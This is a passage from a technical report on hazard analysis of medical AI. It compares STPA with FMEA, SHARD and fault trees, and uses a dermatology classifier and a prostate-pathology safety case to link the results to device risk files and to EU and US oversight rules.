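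| Photographs read again | Alarm if the reader finds | Chance of a false alarm at 98% sensitivity | Chance of an alarm at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | One missed cancer | 21% | 70% |
| All 500 | Four missed cancers | 3% | 85% |

The small audit gives too many false alarms and still misses a serious decline three times in ten. The large one is reasonably reliable, but a clinic with 300 referrals a year would need more than three years to complete it. Small clinics would have to pool their results, which the supplier or a public body could organise. In November 2026 the US patient safety organisation ECRI announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is still looking for hospitals to take part.

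In the meantime, the clinic can watch for changes that are detectable without a confirmed diagnosis. Dolin and colleagues recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a decline in performance. A shift in the share of "melanoma" labels or in the patients' ages would show up within weeks. Such a shift may be harmless, so it should lead to an audit rather than a suspension. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) propose using a group of other models to flag low-confidence results. This also works without confirmed diagnoses, but it would miss errors that all the models share.

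### Who can switch it off

An indicator protects patients only if its owner can act on it. At the conference where ECRI announced the contract, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide who has this authority before introducing a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding the software immediately, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. In the clinic, any dermatologist should be able to disregard a result, and either the head of dermatology or the technology owner should be able to suspend the classifier without asking the other. Restarting it should require both, because the technology owner knows whether the fault is gone and the head of dermatology knows whether the clinic can rely on the results. The dermatologists also need practice working without the classifier, in case regular use has weakened their unaided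 skill.

After a suspension, the head of dermatology has to decide which discharged patients to recall. To do so, they need each patient's photograph, the label and score, the software version, the camera model and the dermatologist's own first reading. The patient in the accident at the start came back after eight months. If the clinic deleted its logs after 30 days, as the VA does, it couldn't find the other patients sent home because of the same fault.

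## What STPA finds that component-level analysis misses, and what it misses itself

Most of the radiotherapy analyses that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which is older and more familiar than STPA. A hospital may reasonably ask whether FMEA would have found the same dangers with less work, so a team that proposes STPA has to explain what it adds.

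### The older methods on one lesion

| Method | How it works | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Analysts list the ways each component or step could fail, with the effects | The classifier labels a melanoma "benign", so the patient may go untreated |
| Fault tree | Analysts start from an accident and work down to the combinations of events that could cause it | A melanoma goes untreated because the classifier and the dermatologist both miss it |
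| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | A team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to what the design intends | "Less": the photograph gets less light than it should |
| SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) | A variant of HAZOP for computer systems, which applies "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value" to each flow of information | "Late": the label appears after the patient has left |

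A fault tree can mislead when the analyst treats the clinician and the AI as separate components. Suppose the analyst joins a classifier's miss and a dermatologist's miss with an AND gate, so a cancer gets through only if both miss it. If the classifier misses 2% of cancers and the dermatologist working alone would miss 11.5%, the predicted miss rate is 0.02 × 0.115, or 0.23%. In a thousand referrals that include 60 cancers, that is 0.14 missed cancers.

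But the AND gate assumes that either the AI or the dermatologist can stop the error alone, whereas the dermatologist makes a single decision after seeing the AI's label. By the earlier rough calculation, she would also miss 0.4 cancers by accepting a wrong "benign" and 2.4 by rejecting a correct "melanoma", bringing the total to about 2.9, roughly twenty times the tree's figure. An analyst could add both branches to the tree, but only after realising that a correct answer from one of them can be discarded when the two work together.

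### The York safety case

In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) used SHARD to analyse software from the company Paige that was being trialled at three NHS trusts. The team came from the University of York, Oxford's hospitals and university, and Paige. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting.

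The software classifies each scanned slide of prostate tissue as suspicious for cancer or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks a single spot, the focus, where cancer is most likely. It also provides a tissue map that fades out the areas it doesn't classify as suspicious, and a Gleason score, which grades how aggressive the cancer looks. The pathologist clicks a button to see these results and makes the final diagnosis.

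The team applied SHARD's guide words to the clinical workflow, with "incorrect" in place of "value", and identified eight hazards:

| Guide word | Hazard | Severity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The software misses cancer on a slide | Significant | Moderate |
| Commission | The software flags a benign slide | Significant | Moderate |
| Incorrect | It flags a cancerous slide, but the focus is on benign tissue | Negligible | Minor |
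| Incorrect | The map leaves out part of the tumour | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | The map shows the tumour and some benign tissue | Minor | Moderate |
| Incorrect | The map shows only benign tissue | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | The Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Moderate | Moderate |
| Late | The output is delayed | Negligible | Minor |
| Early | Not applicable | | |

All eight describe the software's output. In STPA they would be flaws in the feedback to the pathologist, and so possible causes of a hazard. Jia and colleagues use the broader ISO 14971 definition of a hazard, so their list is legitimate. But a list of output deviations cannot capture an accident in which the output is correct.

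Jia and colleagues ruled out "early" because they considered that early output has no practical meaning here. The software can't finish too soon, but a pathologist can see the result too soon, before studying the slide. The FDA had approved the detection software only for use after the pathologist's own judgement, whereas the British trusts used it for concurrent reading. Jia and colleagues also praise the button that hides the result, because it encourages pathologists to make an independent assessment, but their list doesn't include the hazard this button guards against, which is seeing the result too early.

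The ratings also account for errors that pathologists correct, but not for errors that the software causes them to make. For probability, the team estimated how often the software would misbehave and left out any intervention by pathologists, because they judged that clinicians are very good at keeping harm from reaching patients. But the severity ratings do take pathologists into account. A delay is rated negligible because pathologists can work without the AI, and a misplaced focus is rated negligible because they rarely rely on the AI alone.

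Clinicians also don't reliably catch harmful recommendations. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of a language-model adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) ended up in the final records. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure, so a bad recommendation in the record doesn't always harm the patient.

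Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully evaluate how well pathologists and the software work together. They leave over-reliance and under-reliance to future work, which they believe must be done in real clinical settings.

### The pathologist who changed a correct diagnosis

Jia and colleagues report a case from an earlier study of the same software. A pathologist had correctly diagnosed a slide as cancerous. The software also classified it as cancerous, but focused on a benign spot. After seeing this, the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign.

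Two correct classifications had produced a wrong diagnosis. A test of the software's accuracy on whole slides would count this one as a success.

Jia and colleagues don't give the pathologist's reasons for the change, but it could have seemed sensible. The focus is supposed to mark the spot where cancer is most likely, so a pathologist who believed this and saw that the spot was benign could conclude that the rest of the slide must be benign too.

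An STPA team could reach this accident as follows:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with prostate cancer has a report that says "benign" |
| Control structure | The pathologist controls the report. The slide, the software's classification and its focus are separate sources of feedback |
| Unsafe control action | The pathologist reports a slide as benign when it contains cancer |
| Loss scenario | The slide and the classification indicate cancer, but the pathologist takes the benign focus as evidence that the whole slide is benign |
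| Constraint | A benign focus must not be enough to overturn a diagnosis of cancer |
| Requirement | When a pathologist changes "cancer" to "benign" on a slide that the software flagged, the software shall hold the report until a second pathologist has reviewed the slide |

The requirement works only if the pathologist records a diagnosis before clicking the button.

SHARD did identify the misplaced focus, so the York analysis contained the first part of this accident. The second part is what the pathologist concluded from that focus, which the team is prompted to consider when it fills in the step 4 template for unsafe controller behaviour. However, the table starts from a known accident, and a team without a pathologist might have filled in the same template and never thought of the focus.

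Jia and colleagues kept the severity at negligible because the earlier study didn't include the tissue map, which now shows every suspicious area, and because pathologists in the current trial had still found the cancer when the focus was wrong. In one patient, the focus was on benign tissue while the map correctly included a 0.6-millimetre area of cancer. This is good evidence that the map helps. But the same detection software produces the map and the focus, and the team's list includes the possibility that the map shows only benign tissue. If both pointed to benign tissue, the pathologist would have two apparent reasons to abandon a correct diagnosis. One reversal can't show how often this happens. Jia and colleagues say they would raise the rating if pathologists began to search the rest of the slide less carefully.

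The dermatologist could make a similar mistake. Suppose the classifier correctly returns "melanoma", but the heat map highlights a hair lying across the mole. She concludes that the classifier was reacting to the hair and prepares to discharge the patient. Because the clinic requires a second review of any discharge after a "melanoma" label, a colleague could catch the mistake.

### What the York methods did find

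The York team began by mapping how slides and results moved through the hospital, which uncovered a danger the supplier could hardly have predicted. One hospital didn't want Paige's software to have patients' identities, so its IT staff removed them before sending the slides and reattached them to the results afterwards. This created a new way for a result to end up with the wrong patient. As a safeguard, the hospital generated a unique link for each patient, which pathologists open from the laboratory's system.

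The three trusts had each connected the software differently. One linked it directly to the laboratory system, another linked it to the system that tracks specimens, and the third uploaded images to the cloud once a day. An analysis of the software alone would have missed these differences. An STPA could also miss them if the analyst drew "the AI" as a single box.

The mapping also made the severity ratings more realistic. Pathologists diagnose a patient from many slides, so a missed cancer on one slide may do no harm if the software and the pathologist find it on another. In one patient, the software wrongly flagged a benign slide, but a different specimen contained cancer and the overall diagnosis was right.

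Jia and colleagues then drew bow-tie diagrams, which put the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards on the left make the hazard less likely, and safeguards on the right limit the harm. If all the safeguards are on the right, the team knows to look for ways to prevent the hazard. To fill in the right side for the misplaced focus, the team had to decide what it could lead to, and they cite the pathologist's reversal as evidence. Their methods did identify this case, but it then counted for little in the severity rating.

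### What direct comparisons show

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA by having 21 students at the University of Stuttgart apply them to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system, and had two hours per analysis.

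| Average per analysis | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the safety requirements found by all methods | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes spent | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in the first row and the extra time STPA took are statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

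The averages in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests either that the methods never found the same requirement or that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted shared findings more than once. Either way, the row shows how the total findings were divided between the methods, not what share of the real dangers each one found.

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time. The second row probably favours STPA, because the types came partly from a classification by Leveson, who developed the method. With only three reports per method, the experiment is modest evidence that beginners find more with STPA. It counted only requirements for software, so it can't show whether STPA is better at finding problems between software and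 clinicians.

The radiotherapy review lists one study that applied both FMEA and STPA to the same precisely targeted radiation treatment. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and 472 scenarios. One failure mode can have several causes, each of which might count as a separate scenario, so the higher count doesn't mean that STPA found more dangers. The FMEA team ranked its results and identified eight as high-risk, while the STPA results had no ranking. Hindmarsh and colleagues conclude that the two methods focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes and remedies.

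*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* used both SHARD and STPA on the mammography robot. SHARD covered technical and procedural deviations, and STPA covered unsafe actions by radiographers and patients. The results changed 19 existing requirements and added eight new ones:

| Source of the change | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD only | 13 | After a fault, the robot moves to a safe posture that puts little force on the patient |
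| STPA only | 7 | The screen shows whether the robot or the radiographer decides when to proceed |
| Both | 7 | The procedure pauses after a major change in the patient's posture and resumes only after revalidation |

Neither list would have been enough on its own, but these numbers don't show which method is better because the team had divided the work in advance. The team also used SHARD's guide word "early" successfully in this study, for example to identify movement that starts before the software has validated the patient's posture. The gap in the York analysis therefore came from how its team interpreted the guide word, not from a limitation of SHARD.

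### What incident reports can add

Recalls of medical AI devices have involved problems with how people use them as well as faulty software, which is a reason to study how clinicians work with them. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices authorised in the United States up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. Of the recalled devices, 12 had problems with how people used them, 11 with how the software ran, and 10 with the output.

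Ren and colleagues found reports of problems with use for one more recalled device than they did for software problems. These reports don't show that the problems led to the recalls, so they don't establish the paper's claim that problems with use "most often triggered recalls". Devices with usage problems had an estimated 3.3 times the recall risk of others, but the plausible range runs from 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no difference. Most of the recalled products also combined software with hardware. The study still gives a hospital good reason to analyse use as carefully as software.

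Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 analysis of 266 FDA reports about devices with machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm, 9% described effects on the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. These shares can't be converted into rates per use because nobody knows how many times clinicians used the devices without incident. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that such reports rarely separate the AI's contribution from that of the hardware, the workflow or the user.

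*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether the FDA's reporting system captures the problems specific to AI. It might miss cases like the pathologist's reversal, because the software had classified the slide correctly and a hospital would have little reason to report a device fault. Incident reports probably undercount the accidents that STPA is designed to find.

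### The case against STPA

STPA gives no probabilities for its scenarios. A clinic still has to decide which scenarios to address first, even if, as STPA's defenders can argue, a wrong requirement or a misunderstanding has no meaningful failure rate.

The numbers in a typical hospital FMEA are less informative than they look, because they are judgements. Teams usually rate how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, each from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes methods that rely mainly on expert judgement from those that rely on probabilities. Hospital FMEA belongs in the first group, though it may look like the second.

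Suppose the clinic rates a wrong "benign" label at 2 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 5 for detection, which multiply to 90. An appointment reminder with the wrong time might get 6, 4 and 5, for a score of 120. With a threshold of 100, the most common in the radiotherapy review, only the reminder would count as high-risk. Of the 26 studies with a threshold of this kind, 11 guarded against this by also setting one for severity alone. Hindmarsh and colleagues also warn against comparing scores between hospitals. An STPA team can derive a severity rating from the losses and use it without multiplying it by guesses about occurrence and detection.

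Another criticism of STPA is that its results depend on who does the analysis, as the narrow boundary of the dermoscopy study shows. FMEA and SHARD have the same weakness. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) lists dependence on the analyst's judgement as a characteristic of FMEA, and the two SHARD teams reached very different results with the word "early". But STPA leaves more decisions to the analyst, who has to choose the losses and draw the control structure before there is anything to check.

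STPA also has no measure of completeness, and even a full grid of scenarios can leave out causes. The clinic can roughly estimate how many scenarios are missing with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two analysts work separately on the same UCAs. Suppose one finds 20 scenarios and the other finds 15, including 10 of the first analyst's 20. The second analyst has found half of the first analyst's scenarios. If the second analyst has also found half of all the scenarios, there are about 30 (15 ÷ 0.5). Together the analysts have found 25, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. But if the lists hardly overlap, the clinic knows its analysis is far from complete.

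STPA can produce long lists, and few clinics could act on 472 scenarios. FMEA can produce long lists too, and the radiotherapy review includes one with 594 entries, but its scores give the team a way to shorten them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests starting with the most important losses and adding the others later. The clinic would analyse missed melanomas first and unnecessary biopsies afterwards. Teams can also group scenarios by remedy, since a locked result panel addresses several of them.

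Without this grouping, the remedies can become a burden. One small STPA in the radiotherapy review recommended more than 97 remedies for 97 scenarios. Across all methods in the review, the most common remedies were new procedures (in 62% of studies), extra checks (54%) and training (44%). Most remedies added work, and no study recommended dropping a safeguard that protected against only minor risks. A clinic could require the team to name an existing check to remove for each new one it proposes, or explain why none can be removed.

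The most serious objection to STPA is that there is little evidence it prevents harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months analysing the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but it is Google's own judgement in hindsight and concerns service failures rather than harm to patients. In radiotherapy, Hindmarsh and colleagues found that many hazard analyses, whatever the method, didn't clearly report what effect they had.

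The older methods have the same gap, but this doesn't make the evidence for STPA stronger. A hospital could run a useful test at little cost. Before introducing an AI tool, one team would analyse it with STPA and another with FMEA, and someone outside both teams would lock the results away. Two years later, reviewers who don't know which method produced which list would count how many of the incidents that had occurred were on each one. The radiotherapy review includes a 2015 study that compared an FMEA with incident reports, so the approach is feasible. The test would show which method predicts incidents better. To find out whether the analyses prevent incidents, researchers would have to compare hospitals that acted on the results with hospitals that had no such analysis.

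### When to combine methods

STPA should come first when a clinician and an AI share a decision, because the team needs patient-level hazards and a control structure to judge which technical faults matter. The other methods can then fill in details that STPA tends to leave vague:

| What the team needs to know | Method to add | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| How information can go wrong between computer systems | SHARD | The photograph reaches the classifier with another patient's number |
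| How equipment can break | FMEA | The light in the dermoscope fades |
| How likely several independent failures are to coincide | Fault tree | The main server and its backup are both down |
| Whether the safeguards prevent a hazard or only limit its effects | Bow tie | Most measures against a missed melanoma apply after the patient has gone home |

The team also needs to know how the AI fails, which no general method can tell them. The York team learned, for example, that Paige's software may mark too much tissue when samples lie close together on a slide. Jia and colleagues propose a shared catalogue of such faults for pathology software. A similar list for skin images might include pen marks, hair and poor focus. The team could go through it when explaining a wrong label in step 4.

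Combining methods isn't always worth the effort. If the clinic replaces a broken camera with an identical one, a short FMEA is enough. If it moves from second reading to concurrent reading without changing any equipment, FMEA and fault trees will add little, and the team should repeat steps 2 to 4 of STPA.

A hospital that already has an FMEA or SHARD analysis of its AI can extend it. For each faulty output listed, the team can work out what the clinician would believe and do after seeing it. The team should then add a row for correct output, which these methods normally leave out, and look for ways it could also lead to harm, as with the hair on the dermatologist's heat map.

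## Using the results in a medical device risk file

A team that has finished an STPA still has to fit the results into documents designed for other methods. The supplier of the dermatologist's classifier keeps a risk management file under ISO 14971 and a usability file under IEC 62366-1. In England, a hospital that connects the classifier to its IT systems may also need a safety case under the NHS standard DCB0160. STPA can supply much of the content for all three, but not the probabilities that a risk file normally contains.

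### Translating the terms

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the third edition of ISO 14971, sets out how manufacturers identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work. The table matches the standard's terms to those of STPA, with one entry from the clinic's analysis.

| ISO 14971 | Meaning | Closest STPA term | Entry for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Potential source of harm | None | A melanoma mistaken for a harmless mole |
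| Sequence of events | What leads to the hazardous situation | Unsafe control action and loss scenario | The dermatologist sees an irregular border, lets a wrong "benign" label outweigh it and discharges the patient |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstance that exposes people to a hazard | Hazard | H-A: a patient with a melanoma leaves the clinic's care without a biopsy or a planned follow-up |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, property or the environment | Loss | L-A: the patient dies or suffers serious harm from the melanoma |
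| Risk control | Decisions and measures that keep risk within set levels | Safety constraint and the requirements that enforce it | The software hides its result until she records a reading, and a discharge after "suspicious" needs a second review |

The word "hazard" causes the most trouble, because an STPA hazard belongs in the standard's "hazardous situation" column. It's also unclear what belongs in the "hazard" column for diagnostic software. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out that incorrect information can't harm anyone directly and is only a link in a chain of causes. It suggests defining a hazard more narrowly, either as the last element in the chain before the hazardous situation or as external behaviour or failure of the device that contributes to harm.

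If hazards are defined by device behaviour, a wrong "benign" label is a hazard, but a correct "melanoma" label that the dermatologist rejects has no obvious place in the file. By the earlier rough calculation, rejected warnings cause six times as many missed cancers as accepted errors. The table therefore uses the last element in the chain as the hazard, because it covers both.

Not every STPA loss counts as harm. Of the four losses in the dermoscopy study by Hagiwara and colleagues, only patient harm (L-1) clearly does. The team can keep the other three in its STPA but should not copy them into the harm column.

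The standard also has a clause on risks that arise from risk control measures. The supplier added the language-model summary as a safeguard, so the analysis of that summary belongs under this clause.

### Risk without a probability

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An STPA team can take the severity from the loss, but the method produces no probability. This doesn't disqualify the results. If a manufacturer can't estimate the probability, ISO 14971 has it list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate and control the risk. The manufacturer still needs some way to set priorities, and each of the usual ways has a weakness:

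| How to fill the probability column | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Assume that the harm will occur and rank by severity alone | Every scenario that ends in an untreated melanoma ranks the same, and a safeguard that makes it rarer doesn't change the rank |
| Ask experts for a rating | The rating is a judgement that looks like a measurement |
| Borrow a rate from published experiments | The clinicians, cases and software were different |
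| Measure the rate in tests with the product's own users | Rare events need many readings, and people may be more careful during a test |

Borrowed rates can be useful because many risk files only sort probabilities into broad bands. At the rate in the CORA experiment, dermatologists who accept wrong "benign" labels would miss about 0.4 cancers per thousand referrals, or 1 in 2,500. The lung pathology trial found about one harmful adoption for every ten wrong predictions, which would give 0.12 per thousand, or about 1 in 8,300. These estimates differ by a factor of three, but if each band covers a factor of ten, both fall in the band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Rejected warnings, at 2.4 per thousand or about 1 in 420, belong in the next band up.

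There are two complications. These figures include every kind of skin cancer, so the figures for melanoma would be lower and might fall into a lower band. They also give the probability of the hazardous situation, not of harm:

probability of harm = probability of the hazardous situation × probability that it leads to harm

If one missed melanoma in four caused serious harm, a hazardous situation with a probability of 1 in 2,500 would lead to harm in 1 in 10,000 referrals. The chance that a missed melanoma causes serious harm depends on how soon someone finds it, so a recall procedure can reduce the risk even if it prevents no wrong discharges.

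The clinic can use the test with planted labels to estimate the risk that remains after it introduces its safeguards. Even with no wrong discharges in 60 "suspicious" readings, the true rate could be about 5%. In a thousand referrals, the classifier would miss about 1.1 cancers that the dermatologist would recognise on her own. If she discharged 5% of those patients, accepting the classifier's errors would cause about 0.055 missed cancers per thousand referrals, or 1 in 18,000, which is one band lower than before. This estimate assumes that the test cases resemble the clinic's own.

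A long list of scenarios can also hide an unacceptable total risk. Suppose the manufacturer accepts any risk below 1 in 1,000, and the team finds 20 separate scenarios for H-A, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each scenario passes, but together they amount to 1 in 500, which is above the limit. The standard requires the manufacturer to evaluate the overall residual risk, which should reveal this, but only if someone adds up the probabilities. It is safer to estimate one probability for H-A as a whole and use the scenarios to work out how to reduce it.

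ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels. A supplier that uses STPA should therefore decide in advance how to handle scenarios it can't quantify. A sensible rule is to require a control for any scenario that could end in death, whatever its probability. Where there is no evidence, the supplier should write "not estimated" in the file, since readers may later mistake a guessed number for a finding. Jia and colleagues also accept that some estimates can only be qualitative.

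### The usability file and the safety case

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for designing medical devices that people can use safely. The manufacturer describes the users and their surroundings, identifies errors they could make, and tests the finished screen in the situations where an error could cause harm. STPA's lack of probabilities matters less here because the manufacturer can test all of these situations or choose among them by the severity of the possible harm.

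DCB0160 applies to the hospital. Jia and colleagues explain that it requires a safety case, which may be a legal duty on top of device regulation when a hospital builds a device into its health IT. Approval of the classifier alone isn't enough, because the safety case has to cover this hospital's cameras, staff and reading mode.

| STPA result | In the usability file | In the hospital's safety case |
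|---|---|---|
| Control structure | Who uses the classifier, for which decisions | The operating environment, including the reading mode and software version |
| Unsafe control actions | Possible errors by the dermatologist or nurse | Entries in the log of hazards |
| Loss scenarios | Situations to test, such as a wrong label with a convincing heat map | Local causes, such as a full afternoon or a lost booking |
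| Constraints and requirements | The specification of the screen | The reasons for believing that each hazard is under control |
| Tests with clinicians | The final evaluation of the screen | Evidence, if the clinic works in a similar way |
| Assumptions about the boundary | Conditions for using the product | Conditions under which the argument holds |

The supplier can easily leave out of both files the scenario in which a dermatologist reads the classifier's wrong "benign" label correctly and follows it. The usability team may say that she used the screen as intended, so the problem is the classifier's accuracy. The team responsible for accuracy may reply that the clinician is there to catch such errors. STPA puts the wrong label and her response in the same scenario, which the supplier should enter in both files with a cross-reference. The usability test then has to include wrong labels,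 because people who rely too much on the software will do very well if it is right in every test case.

The hospital also has to decide who makes each change. A clinic can introduce a second review itself, but it needs the supplier to build the locked result panel. If the hospital's IT team instead modifies the product and makes it available under the hospital's name, the hospital counts as the manufacturer of the modified device under ISO 14971. The hospital should settle who makes the change with the supplier before its IT team writes any code.

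### What the law requires

None of the rules below requires STPA. In their analysis for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Thomas and colleagues remarked that no hazard analysis of any kind appears to be required there. Guidance that describes particular methods tends to favor older ones. For example, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the companion guide to ISO 14971, covers FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP in its annex on techniques, but not STPA. A manufacturer may still use STPA if the resulting risk file meets ISO 14971.

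In the European Union, the AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body, which normally includes diagnostic software. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text of the Act's rule on human oversight. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article doesn't name a method of analysis, but the clinic's results match its requirements well:

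| What the person overseeing the system must be able to do | Result from the clinic's analysis |
|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits | Show the classifier's sensitivity for the patient's skin tone |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Hide the result until she records a reading; test staff with planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Show no percentage that nobody has checked against patient outcomes |
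| Disregard or override the output | Let her order a biopsy without an extra step |
| Stop the system safely | Name the people who can suspend the classifier |

The clinic's second review after a "melanoma" label makes it harder for clinicians to override the AI and discharge the patient. This is probably compatible with Article 14, since clinicians still make the decision and the measures only have to be "appropriate and proportionate". The supplier should still record why it restricts discharges but not biopsies.

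Article 14's provision on automation bias concerns only whether people can remain aware of the bias, and awareness alone did not protect the trained physicians in Pakistan. The article also names over-reliance but not the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context matters in the clinic example because the supplier can redesign the screen but can't lengthen the dermatologist's appointments. Suppliers can specify measures for the hospital to carry out, and an STPA that includes the schedule would give them specific measures to request.

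These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, have an earlier date of 2 December 2027. A classifier already on the market by August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which may affect public hospitals.

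The Omnibus could also narrow the duties. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the AI Act, including Article 14, need not apply in full. A separate reform, proposed by the Commission in December 2025, might go further. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this would take medical devices out of the AI Act. RAPS reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal. In late November, Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the full Parliament would vote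 in December. A supplier should therefore design for effective oversight now and add the legal cross-references once the rules are settled.

In the United States, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. The statute exempts some decision support from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images, so the dermatologist's classifier remains a device. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software covers risk management, the user interface and how well clinicians perform with the AI. A planted-error test would be useful evidence of clinicians' performance. Suppliers should check whether a final version has replaced the draft before they prepare a submission. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors describes FMEA and fault trees as ways to find errors in use.

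### Do existing standards neglect the clinician?

Hagiwara and colleagues justify their use of STPA partly by arguing that existing standards don't adequately address how clinicians interact with AI. They write that ISO 14971 focuses mainly on risks that lead directly to patient harm, and that European device law predates the widespread use of AI and offers little guidance on this interaction.

ISO 14971 supports only part of this. The standard explicitly includes usability in its scope, and it defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as unintended use that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", by professionals as well as lay people, whether deliberate or not. If the instructions tell the dermatologist to verify each result, accepting one unchecked when she is busy fits that definition. A supplier therefore can't leave over-reliance out of the file by blaming the clinician. However,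 the standard doesn't provide a way to work out when she would rely on the software too much, and why.

The study's reference list also omits the two texts that most directly challenge its claim. IEC 62366-1 is entirely about how people use devices. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, mentions automation bias by name and requires that people can interpret the output. Interaction between clinicians and AI was therefore already a regulatory concern when the study appeared in July 2026.

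A narrower version of the claim has independent support. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* summarises an article in *NEJM AI* by researchers from Dresden, Oxford and Geneva. They reviewed usability and safety standards, regulatory guidelines and research on medical AI, consulted experts, and concluded that existing requirements only partly address many of the risks that arise when people use medical AI. Their conclusion is an expert judgement rather than a measurement of harm, but their review included the usability standards that Hagiwara and colleagues left out.

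The Dresden team identified seven main risks and wrote recommendations that manufacturers can add to their existing files. They advise manufacturers to define which tasks belong to the person and which to the system, provide a fallback for failures, and watch for over-reliance after the product is on sale. The team has not yet tested the recommendations in pilot projects. The advice is deliberately general, so a manufacturer still needs a method such as STPA to turn "watch for over-reliance" into an indicator with a threshold and an owner.

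The risks also make a good checklist for an STPA. The clinic's analysis already covers misread outputs, misplaced trust, automation bias, loss of skill and errors after system changes. It doesn't cover stress caused by the technology, or "indication creep", in which people gradually start using a product for purposes its maker never intended. A dermatologist who finds the classifier reliable on moles might try it on a dark streak under a fingernail, which can also be melanoma. If the supplier never tested it on nails, a "benign" label is little evidence that the streak is harmless. The software could prompt for the body site before each photograph and return no result for nails.
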